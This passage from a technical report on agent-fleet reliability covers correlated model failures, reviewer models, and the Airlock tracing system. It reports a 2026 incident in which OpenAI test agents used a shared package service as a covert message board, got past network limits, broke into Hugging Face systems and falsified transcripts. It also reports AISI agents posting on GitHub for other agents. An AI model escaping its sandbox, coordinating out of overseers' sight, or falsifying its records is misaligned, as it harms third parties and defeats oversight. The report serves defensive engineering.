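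## Running different models in different cells

Identical agents fail together because they share a model, so the shop could run one model in ten of its cells and a different model in the other ten. A phrase that makes one model issue double refunds may have no effect on the other. The benefit depends on how often the two models fail on the same inputs. Researchers studied this question for ordinary software long before language models existed.

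### N-version programming

In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write a program from the same specification. All the versions run on the same input, and a majority vote decides the output. If three versions fail independently, each on one input in 1,000, two or more of them fail together on about three inputs in a million.

In 1986 Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million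 simulated cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened only about 126 times. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

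Nobody had copied anyone else's work, and the shared faults appeared in programs from both universities. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. More than one student tested for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and three former students objected that Knight and Leveson's programmers had worked too casually on too small a problem, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to their own experiment, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

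In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the other experiment had counted identical faults in the code, not failures on the same input. Two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so rare identical faults don't show that failures are independent. The reply is one side's account, but it also reports that a NASA-led study of 20 programs, which one of the critics had worked on, rejected independence. Another critic, Lyu, still called the question debatable in 2005 in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, written with Cai and Vouk.

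Knight and Leveson found that voting still reduced failures. Their reply gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three, so voting made failures about 17 times rarer. It would have made them about 600 times rarer if the programs had failed independently.

That gap matters most where failures must be extremely rare. US regulators expect critical aircraft systems to fail at most about once in a billion hours, or 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming failures are independent at such low rates.

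### The same experiment with coding agents

Writing N versions of a program costs about N times as much as writing one, so developers mostly used N-version programming for safety-critical work. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions much cheaper, so people have started experimenting with the method.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to coding agents across 23 models, five harnesses and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of these programs made no mistakes in a million further tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 that would be expected if they failed independently. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake,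 using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several harnesses.

Majority votes among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 tests and accounted for more than half of the original average. Voting helped much less when programs made the same mistakes, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 tests.

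*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the style of the prompt made almost no difference, so the shop can't expect much from giving its cells different system prompts instead of different models. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size.

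### How much do models' errors overlap?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choices. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An operator who picks the two best models available may therefore get two that make similar mistakes.

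The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the chance that a second model fails when the first does. It matters for voting, where two identical wrong answers can win. The blast radius is about the same whether two models mishandle a refund the same way or differently.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), all 67 models, from 21 providers, got the same 17 of 330 maths problems wrong (5.2%). Predicting this rate from the error correlations between pairs of models gave only 2.3%. Data on pairs can therefore make a large group look safer than it is, although this problem doesn't arise with only two models.

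Question format also affected how often all the models failed together. At least one model answered each of 79 multiple-choice science questions correctly, but when Chen removed the answer options, all the models failed on the same ten. Agents seldom choose from a list of four actions, so the version without options is probably the better guide to their behaviour. These counts are small, and an error in the answer key would look the same as a joint failure.

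It would help to know in advance which models fail on different inputs. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for signs of this in how 38 models write. They used file compression to compare the models' answers to open-ended prompts, since two texts compress better together when they share patterns. They then checked how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks.

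Pairs of models that shared fewer patterns in their writing had fewer joint failures. Joint failure beyond chance was 48% lower in the least similar pairs than in the most similar, though even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance. Differences in the meaning of the answers did not predict joint failure. The compression measure is only a rough guide, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for meaning and ability.

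### From answers to actions

These question-answering tests show that buying models from two companies doesn't guarantee independent failures, but they don't measure how often two models would mishandle the same refund. The models answered without tools, while the shop's agents can look up an order, read an error message and try something else. Agents can also fail in more ways, such as making the right decision and then carrying it out on the wrong account.

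*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* provides closer evidence, because its missions included order arithmetic and refund policies, and code scored the results. As described earlier, when two agents used the same model, both failed in 90% of the missions where at least one did. This share fell to 74% when the second agent used a different model from the same company, and to 79% when it used one from another company. The lower figure doesn't make staying with the same company safer, because the second model from that company was weaker and often failed alone, which lowers the percentage. After allowing for this, the study found no consistent benefit from changing company as well as model.

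In another test, where the agents could not read each other's work, using a model from another company lowered the share from about 83% to 64%. All the models in these comparisons were small, and the overlap may be larger or smaller with stronger ones.

The shop would have to measure how much the models' failures overlap on its own work. It could run both models on the same few thousand past cases in a test copy of its harness and count how often the second fails where the first failed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends repeating such measurements after every model update. It also warns that different vendor labels are weak evidence that models fail independently, because vendors train on overlapping public data and may build on the same base models.

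### Splitting 20 cells between two models

Suppose the shop runs model A in ten cells and model B in the other ten. In any month, each model has a 1% chance of meeting a trigger that reaches all its cells and makes its agents fail. The overlap, c, is the chance that a trigger that defeats one model also defeats the other. If unrelated triggers never strike at the same time, then

chance of losing the whole fleet = c × 1%

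chance of losing exactly half = 2 × (1 − c) × 1%.

| Fleet | Lose everything | Lose exactly half | Lose at least half |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Two models, overlap 0 | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Two models, overlap 0.3 | 0.3% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| Two models, overlap 0.6 | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.4% |

Adding a second model makes a total failure less likely but losing at least half the fleet more likely, because the shop is exposed to the flaws of both models. The average loss is 1% of the fleet a month in every row.

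An overlap of 0.6 is not especially pessimistic. *The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) found correlations of about 0.40 to 0.65 between the errors of five models on 500 everyday calculations. If two models fail rarely and at the same rate, their overlap is about equal to the correlation between their errors. The 64% from the agent test corresponds to an overlap of nearly 0.8. But the models failed often on both tests, so neither gives the overlap for rare flaws.

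The split reduces the expected harm if losing the whole fleet does more than twice as much harm as losing half. The overlap affects only the size of the benefit. For the shop, a total loss is probably well over twice as harmful, because half the fleet can still serve the most urgent customers. It can't serve everyone, since each cell has only 10% spare capacity.

The threshold is higher if the second model is less reliable. Suppose model B meets harmful triggers twice as often as model A, and the overlap is the share of A's triggers that also make B fail. Splitting the fleet then reduces expected harm only if losing the whole fleet is more than 3 times as bad as losing half of it when the overlap is 0, 3.4 times when it is 0.3, and 4.5 times when it is 0.6.

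Running two models also makes some flaws easier to recognise, much as a canary cell does. If refunds suddenly rise in all ten of model A's cells but in none of model B's, and both groups of cells serve similar customers, staff have good reason to suspect model A.

Running different models doesn't correct a mistake in the instructions they share, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out. If the refund policy says "within 30 days" without specifying whether the count starts at order or delivery, both models may choose the same wrong reading. A date bug in their shared harness would also affect both.

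### What a second model costs

A split fleet handles each case once, so it doesn't multiply model calls as voting does. Its largest drawback may be weaker performance on ordinary days. In the business tasks that Li and colleagues used, Claude Opus 5 failed 34% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 42%. A fleet split evenly between them would fail 38% of the time, four points more than with Claude Opus 5 alone. On 200,000 tasks a day, that would be 8,000 extra failures. The shop's ordinary cases are probably easier than those tests, but it would still accept extra failures every day to avoid an event that might happen once in several years.

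When models vote on an answer, their ability can matter more than their variety. Chen found that on hard questions, votes among three models were on average ten percentage points less accurate than the best of the three, because the weaker models outvoted it. When the models had similar ability, a mixed group did about three points better than repeated attempts by the best model. Nogueira and colleagues found that groups of five programs from one model gained less from voting than mixed groups but were right more often, 94% of the time compared with 91%.

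Running two models roughly doubles the work of testing. Each new prompt or tool needs a canary cell for each model, and the earlier check of 1,600 cases would take 266 hours of staff time instead of 133. Rare flaws also take longer to appear, because each model handles only half the tasks. A flaw that occurs once in 100,000 tasks has an 86% chance of appearing at least once in a day if the whole fleet runs on one model, but 63% if only half the fleet does.

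The models may also use the same tools differently. When a search returns nothing, one may treat the order as nonexistent while the other searches again with a different spelling. The shop would probably need two sets of prompts and separate breaker thresholds, and every addition to the harness can introduce new faults. Customers with identical cases may also get different answers.

Running the second model in only two of the 20 cells would be cheaper. A flaw in the main model could still stop 90% of the fleet, but the shop would have a replacement that already works with its tools. It could move the other cells to that model in waves, if the second provider had enough capacity.

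### Reviewers that share the agents' model

Operators often have a second agent check the first one's work. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* reports that this reviewer is very often the same model with a different prompt. Suppose a shop's agents attempt 100 wrong refunds, and the reviewer normally misses 10% of errors. If its mistakes are unrelated to the agents' mistakes, it approves about ten of the refunds. But if 60 of the 100 come from a misreading that the reviewer shares, it may approve all 60 and about four of the other 40.

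Kim and colleagues observed this effect when they used one model's answers to grade those of other models. The grading model overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

A different model can catch some errors that the original model misses. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, not from using two different models. A cheaper model from another company was no better at reviewing than Opus 4.6.

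*Gym-Anything* (2026) gives a small example from agents that build test environments. When a model checked its own work on one program, it found the main problem, missing data. A different model found the missing data, a wrong file location and two other faults.

Results for coding agents are less encouraging. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code written by various models, half correct and half wrong. Seven of the reviewers accepted 77–95% of the wrong code. The other three, including GPT-6 Astra, rejected 41–58% of the correct code. The reviewers had limited information and might do better if they could check more of the facts.

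A reviewer that refused 41% of correct refunds would be useless to the shop. Its agents issue 1,800 refunds a minute, so the reviewer would block more than 700 a minute. A circuit breaker that counted those refusals would open almost at once.

The shop can also check actions with fixed rules in code, or have people do it.

| Reviewer | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Same model as the agents | Slips that vary from run to run | Shares the agents' misreadings |
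| Different model | Misreadings specific to the agents' model | Still shares many errors and may refuse correct work |
| Fixed rules in code | Limits that software can check exactly | Catch only what someone wrote a rule for |
| People | Rare, serious or unclear cases | Slow, and can share misconceptions too |

A fixed rule, such as the limit on total refunds per order described earlier, works the same way whichever model runs the agents, because it doesn't depend on how the model interprets the customer's email. But that limit wouldn't stop a refund of a permitted amount to the wrong customer. If all 20 cells use the same rule, a mistake in it also affects all of them, so the shop should release new rules in stages.

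People can't review every action, because at 30 seconds per check, the fleet's 6,000 actions a minute would keep 3,000 reviewers busy. But the shop closes only about ten customer accounts a day, so staff could easily review every closure. They may still miss errors, as Anthropic's paid testers usually did. The 1986 experiment also shows that people who work separately can make the same mistake, so a second human check is not fully independent either.

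For refunds, the shop should start with fixed rules and use a different model for what the rules can't judge. Before relying on that model, the shop should test it on several hundred of its own agents' mistakes, mixed with correct actions. Planted errors are easier to produce but may not include the misreadings that the two models share.

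## Agents that reach one another through messages and shared services

Running different models in different cells limits the damage from one model's flaws. It does little against a false or harmful message, which can mislead an agent whichever model it runs on. Cells can contain such a message, but only if the operator knows every place where one agent can leave something for another to read. In 2026, agents at OpenAI used one such place the company had not planned for.

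### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software, and turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. Each agent ran in its own sandbox with no direct internet access. The agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, a service that fetches packages from the internet and stores copies. Agents in different sandboxes all used this service, and many logged in with the same credential.

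Most of the public evidence comes from two reports, one by OpenAI about its own systems and the other METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, took no payment for the work, and its investigators spent six days at OpenAI. However, OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July and could remove confidential details. The investigators had too many transcripts to read themselves, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. Many of their figures are therefore estimates.

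| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note in the package service, asking others for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service, and an OpenAI team notices one using the message board |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the board, but they let the run continue |
| 4 July | Heavy agent activity brings down the package service |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI rebuilds the service, removes the shared credential and blocks the weaknesses it has found |
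| 7 July | Testing resumes |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 19 July | A new security alert arrives, and staff begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocks ExploitGym completely and links its agents to the break-in |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

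The first note read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found it and similar notes and began to add their own. At this stage they were using the service with the access OpenAI had given them.

On 27 June, security software detected an agent scanning the internal network. Staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the package service.

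OpenAI then treated the matter as a break-in at one service. Staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and started a fresh copy, which erased the messages. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet recognise the board's significance. After the restart, agents got past the network limits again. They also re-created the board, as Scientific American notes, this time by writing their messages in folder names. This required only the permissions that every agent needed to install packages.

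METR counted 53 agents and 1,188 messages on the main new board within three hours of its first message. By 13 July, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had started had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. On 11 July, one agent posted a way into Hugging Face's systems. The share of agents on the board that took part in the attack quickly rose from about 20% to over 90%, and a total of about 700 took part. METR describes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part.

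A large share of the agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face, not OpenAI, ended the attack by shutting out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems.

OpenAI's alert came six days later and concerned its own network. Agents running on a different internal model had found material that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used it to regain administrator access. Data that agents leave in a shared service can therefore affect later agents, even ones that run on another model and start long after the earlier agents have stopped.

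### The missing bulkhead

OpenAI had separated the agents' sandboxes, but agents could still exchange data through the package service. A separate, read-only package source for each run, or at least for each cell, would have let them install software without being able to leave anything for one another. This bulkhead is in the earlier checklist for agent cells. Removing the shared credential was not enough, because agents could still see one another's entries in the rebuilt service.

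Separate services would have greatly reduced the number of agents that could work together. If all 1,000 agents in the example fleet can message one another, there are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs that can communicate. Splitting the fleet into 20 isolated cells of 50 leaves 20 × 50 × 49 / 2 = 24,500 pairs, or 95% fewer. An agent that discovers a way around a limit can then tell only 49 others.

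Partitions don't stop agents in several cells from developing the same behavior independently. METR found that agents had started another board about five hours before the main one, and that the agent that founded the main board was unaware of it. A likely explanation, according to OpenAI, is that the research model behind most of the activity had trained while the earlier board existed, and that training had sometimes rewarded its agents for using improvised channels. Deleting the messages didn't change the model's weights, so its tendency to use such channels remained.

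About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on that research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident was therefore partly a cascade and partly a common-cause failure. Messages carried discoveries from one agent to the next, but the agents' shared training and similar tasks probably made them more likely to act on what they read. METR had a model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 hoped to learn how the benchmark was scored, while only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

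A message board also weakens the message rate limits described earlier, because any number of readers can see a single post. Once a harmful message is posted, a limit on posting does little to contain it, so the operator has to restrict who can read it.

Agents can also find one another without any internal service. *Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 122 runs of cyber tests with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and included instructions for reusing accounts it had left behind. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts.

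AISI ran the agents in separate virtual machines, which none tried to break out of, but it had deliberately allowed internet access, so the public internet was the shared service. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of an alert on 28 July. The shop should check whether its agents can post on the sites they are allowed to visit. A courier's tracking page is fairly safe if agents can only read it, but a public forum where they can post connects all 20 cells.

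### Signals that could have tripped a breaker

Agents first broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Several earlier events could have tripped a circuit breaker. OpenAI reconstructed many of the dates afterwards from its records, so the table shows events that software could have counted, though staff may not have known about them at the time.

| Signal | Date | Days before the break-in | Level the operator should expect |
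|---|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves a note in the package service | 12 May | 60 | None |
| An agent reaches the internet through that service | 26 May | 46 | None |
| An agent creates an administrator account | 26 June | 15 | None |
| An agent scans the internal network | 27 June | 14 | Some, in a test of attack skills |
| Agents overload the package service | 4 July | 7 | Very rare |
| An agent reaches the internet after the rebuild | 8 July | 3 | None |

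The most useful signals are events that should never happen. A breaker can open the first time an agent creates an administrator account, because no package installation requires one. Opening at the first network scan would have been less suitable, since OpenAI had asked these agents to attack software. This may help explain why staff let the run continue in June, but by then they had also found the message board, which had no legitimate purpose in the test.

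Detection alone is not enough. In June, the security software raised an alert, but people decided the run could continue. A breaker would have paused the run until someone showed that the activity was harmless. False trips would sometimes waste a few hours of testing, but a paused benchmark harms no customers. They would do more harm at the shop, so the shop might pause only the affected cell.

Volume could also have served as a signal. METR reports that the part of the package service that held the main board contained about 20 million entries by 19 July. Based on a sample, fewer than about a million came from ordinary package use. A breaker set at five times the normal volume would therefore have opened well before the total reached 20 million, but neither report gives the daily figures needed to say when.

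Such a breaker should count events at the service rather than rely on agents' own records. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All the cases it saw were small tests, but they show that operators can't safely rely on an agent's record of its actions unless they collect it somewhere the agent can't reach.

OpenAI could also have restarted in stages. Agents reached the internet about three hours after the first runs in METR's data began on 7 July, and the main board appeared within about a day. If OpenAI had started a few hundred agents and watched for outside connections, it would have had a good chance of seeing the problem before starting tens of thousands. A smaller group might have taken longer to reach the internet, but three days passed before the break-in.

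### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires high-risk agents to run in virtual machines with two independent layers of network limits, so that a fault in one layer doesn't let an agent out. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents share. This addresses the missing bulkhead more directly than the July repairs did.

OpenAI has expanded its use of models that monitor agents' written reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity, the opposite of what happened on 27 June. OpenAI is also building tools to stop all tests of one kind and to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

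OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI developed the monitoring knowing about this incident, and doesn't give its false alarm rate. If staff are paged every night for harmless activity, they may soon respond to the pages as they did to the June alert.

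The incident also delayed OpenAI's research. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold. Many other research workloads were to stay paused until they met a stricter security standard.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym tests. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's products instead of the plain prompts used in research tests. OpenAI also found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.

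These are preliminary results, and OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates. For a fleet, even a 100-fold reduction may leave considerable risk. Suppose 5% of agents would try to break out with a plain prompt and 0.05% with the production harness. Among 1,000 agents, the average number that try falls from 50 to 0.5, but the chance that at least one tries is still

1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%.

The harness would help more if it also made other agents less likely to join. OpenAI doesn't report a test in which agents using the production harness come across an existing message board, which would be the closest match to what happened.

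### Containing bad data among agents that must cooperate

OpenAI's agents didn't need to talk to one another, but agents in many fleets do. In the shop, the agents in each cell share a notebook so that one can take over a case from another. Suppose an agent misreads a supplier's email and writes in the notebook that a lamp has been recalled and every buyer is due a full refund. Three other agents read the note before anyone discovers the mistake. Stopping only the agent that wrote it would leave those three issuing refunds, but stopping the whole cell would interrupt 46 agents that never read it.

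*Airlock*, the tracing system described earlier, tries to avoid both problems. It works in five steps:

1. **Recording.** Software on each machine handles every message, shared file and outside action, and logs them in order. Agents hold no credentials for outside systems, so they can't act without this software. If it isn't clear which inputs an agent used, the log counts everything the agent received.
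2. **Raising an alert.** A person or a detector marks an agent or a piece of data as faulty.
3. **Tracing forward.** Airlock marks every agent that read the faulty data, then whatever those agents wrote afterwards, then the agents that read that. Anything an agent wrote before it read the faulty data stays unmarked.
4. **Blocking.** In a full quarantine, Airlock pauses every marked agent and holds its messages and actions. In a selective cut, it blocks only protected actions, such as refunds, and lets other work continue where it can.
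5. **Releasing.** During a selective cut, Airlock may at first block more than it needs to. It waits until every machine has confirmed the blocks and sent its log, and then releases the ones it doesn't need.

To choose a selective cut, Airlock maps every route from the faulty data to protected actions. Each possible block has a weight, based mainly on how much healthy work it would interrupt. The controller looks for the set of blocks that closes every route with the lowest total weight, a standard problem called a minimum cut. It considers only blocks that can take effect in time. By default, it allows up to 400 milliseconds for a command to arrive, plus a 50-millisecond margin, so it doesn't rely on a block against an action due in less than 450 milliseconds.

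In the shop example, a simpler way to compare the options is to count the actions lost. Pausing the three agents that read the note stops 18 actions a minute. Removing only their permission to issue refunds stops about five, and closing the refund tool for the whole cell stops 90. Removing the permission therefore loses the fewest actions. All three options prevent these agents from issuing more mistaken refunds, but none reverses the refunds already issued.

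### How well tracing works

The researchers compared Airlock with simpler controls in 54 runs with planted faults. The last column gives the median share of threatened but healthy work that survived without being redone.

| Control | Runs with no faulty action after the alert | Healthy work kept |
|---|---|---|
| Block the faulty output | 3 of 54 | 100% |
| Cut the faulty agent's future links | 12 of 54 | 100% |
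| Stop the faulty agent's team | 15 of 54 | 99% |
| Stop everything that could depend on it | 54 of 54 | 38% |
| Block all protected actions | 54 of 54 | 65% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 54 of 54 | 83% |
| Airlock, selective cut | 54 of 54 | 100% |

The first three controls usually fail because other agents have already read the faulty output. Cancelling queued actions doesn't solve this either. When the alert arrived, agents had issued only 1 of the 76 faulty actions that were still preventable. The other 75 would have come from work that had not yet started.

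The OpenAI incident gives another reason not to rely on stopping the source. METR estimates that the most active organiser on the message board sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face. Stopping this one organiser after its ideas had spread would have left hundreds of other agents working.

If the alert comes early enough, though, the simplest control can work best. In one test, a smart-home assistant answered 45 questions and controlled a lamp using a faulty schedule. When the researchers blocked the schedule before the assistant read it, all 45 answers were correct and the lamp received no wrong commands. Both versions of Airlock also prevented the wrong commands, but they averaged nine correct answers because they usually acted too late to stop the assistant from reading the schedule. When the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant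 had started, the lamp received 13 wrong commands despite the block on the schedule, as many as with no control.

A selective cut protects only what the operator specifies. In the late-alert test, it stopped every wrong lamp command, but the assistant still gave about 33 wrong answers because the researchers had left answers unprotected. The shop's agents would similarly stop issuing refunds for the lamp but might keep telling customers about a recall that never happened. If false statements could do serious harm, a full quarantine is safer.

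The selective cut has a clearer advantage over full quarantine when most of an agent's work doesn't depend on the bad data. Another smart-home test used one wrong calendar entry and six setups of language models. The assistant still answered five of six questions correctly after the cut, but answered none under full quarantine. When faulty agents were launching many further tasks, the cut kept all the healthy work, while full quarantine kept 54%.

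Another option is to return every agent to an earlier saved state, but the agents may then repeat actions they have already taken. The researchers tested this with LangGraph, a common framework for building agents. The rollback prevented faulty actions after the alert in all 18 runs with faulty data, but kept only 16% of the healthy work. The system then reran 111 tasks and repeated 25 outside actions, which in the shop could mean paying 25 refunds twice.

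### What tracing can miss

Airlock's speed depends on its central log keeping up. In the main tests, Airlock typically had every block confirmed within 0.2 seconds of the alert. But the log fell behind with more than about ten agents on three machines. In a test with 63 agents, it ran as much as 52 to 91 seconds late at the largest setting, and only 1 of 22 runs avoided faulty actions after the alert. A 50-agent cell in the shop takes about 260 to 450 actions during a delay that long. Each cell would therefore need its own log, probably a faster one than the researchers built.

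Tracing also covers only the routes that pass through Airlock's software. Airlock could have traced OpenAI's agents only if its software had handled every request to the package service and recorded which agents saw which entries. The researchers exclude agents that deliberately try to evade the software, as some of OpenAI's agents might have done.

Some systems trace declared dependencies instead of which agents actually read the output, as in the earlier simulation from *Recursive Governance*. This is simpler because it doesn't require a log of every message. But it needs a complete map of dependencies, and it blocks dependents that never used the faulty output. The shop could fall back on such a map when the log is late.

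After containment, staff still have to remove the bad data. Airlock doesn't repair an agent's memory, so an agent that still has the false recall in memory may act on it again after staff release the agent. OpenAI's equivalent was the material that remained in the package service until 19 July.

The larger problem is raising the alert, and the error keeps spreading until someone or something does. Airlock's detectors caught 35 of 36 planted faults in which an agent exceeded its permissions or its time limit, usually within about 0.2 seconds. But a false recall notice exceeds neither, and the agents may not question it. In the calendar tests, the language model that read the false entry accepted it in every run, including all 80 runs with one of the models.

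### How far an undetected error travels

*OrchestraBench* measured this spread by planting an error near the start of a chain of calculations, in which each stage used the previous stage's result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the stages. The table excludes tool failures, and its last column gives the number of later stages an error could reach.

| Stages in the chain | Later stages corrupted, on average | Maximum |
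|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.80 | 3 |
| 7 | 4.67 | 5 |

At each of these lengths, the error reached about 93% of the stages it could. The damage grew with chain length mainly because longer chains had more stages to corrupt. The researchers acknowledge that this growth is partly due to the design, since any wrong number makes later sums wrong too. They also used one model for every stage instead of separate agents, so the results may not carry over directly to a real fleet.

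How often the model recovered depended heavily on the type of error. When a tool failed, the model noticed and did the calculation by hand every time. When an instruction was ambiguous, it reached the right final answer in 30% of cases. It never reached the right answer when the error was false information in its context, a conflict between two earlier results, or a step taken too soon. Retrying didn't fix these three errors, because the cause was still there, and retrying also delayed detection. Two other Claude models showed nearly the same pattern.

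The model stopped such errors mostly because the researchers had given it a correct earlier value. When they repeated the test without that value, the share of errors it recovered from fell from 67% to 8%, no better than with simple rules. The samples were small, with 24 pairs of runs, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The shop therefore gains little by telling each agent to check the previous agent's work, unless it gives the agent something reliable to check against. Suppose seven agents handle a large refund in turn. They read the claim, find the order, check the policy, calculate the amount, approve it, pay it and email the customer. If the second agent copies the wrong price, all five later steps may use it. A fixed rule that compares the amount with the payment record just before the sixth step would stop the wrong refund. A second check right after the order lookup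 would also prevent wasted work in between and show staff where the error began.

The mismatch can serve as the alert that Airlock needs. Software could mark the second agent's output as faulty and trace which other cases had used it. This works only if the payment records are correct, so the shop should let its agents read them but not edit them. If agents could edit them, one false entry could make the check give a wrong result and mislead every agent that relied on it, much as notes in the package service reached agents across OpenAI's tests.

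## Stopping a whole fleet in time

When a shared flaw is active in all 20 cells, the walls between them no longer help, and the operator may have to halt every agent at once. The harm done before that fleet-wide stop works depends on three numbers:

harmful actions = instances × harmful actions per minute × minutes until the halt.

If every action is wrong for ten minutes, the example fleet takes 1,000 agents × 6 actions a minute × 10 minutes = 60,000 harmful actions. If only a canary cell of 50 agents has the flaw, it takes 50 × 6 × 10 = 3,000. A mild flaw can do nearly as much harm as a severe one because people take longer to notice it. A flaw that makes one action in 100 harmful across the fleet causes only 60 harmful actions a minute, but that adds up to 36,000 if staff take ten hours to notice it.

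### Where the minutes go

Before a fleet halts, someone or something must detect the problem, decide to stop the fleet and send the stop command, and the command must then take effect. The times below for these four steps are invented, but they add up to the ten minutes used above.

| Stage | Time | Harmful actions in that time | How to shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | 5 minutes | 30,000 | Count effects across all cells |
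| Deciding | 4 minutes | 24,000 | Let the person on call stop the fleet without asking anyone |
| Sending | 30 seconds | 3,000 | Keep an open connection to every cell |
| Taking effect | 30 seconds | 3,000 | Block actions at the tools |

If engineers halve the last two stages, they prevent 3,000 harmful actions. If a manager gives the on-call staff permission in advance and they decide in one minute instead of four, the shop prevents 18,000. The targets OpenAI set after July 2026 allow up to 30 minutes to alert staff and 30 more to pause, in which time this fleet could take 360,000 actions.

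Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because nobody stopped a faulty system for 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in a settlement, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings. The SEC found that Knight had installed new code on its order router in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. On that server, the setting meant to turn on the new code turned on an abandoned function instead. This function no longer checked whether it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. Knight made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

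Knight could have detected the fault before it did any damage. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool did not display the limit and could not block orders.

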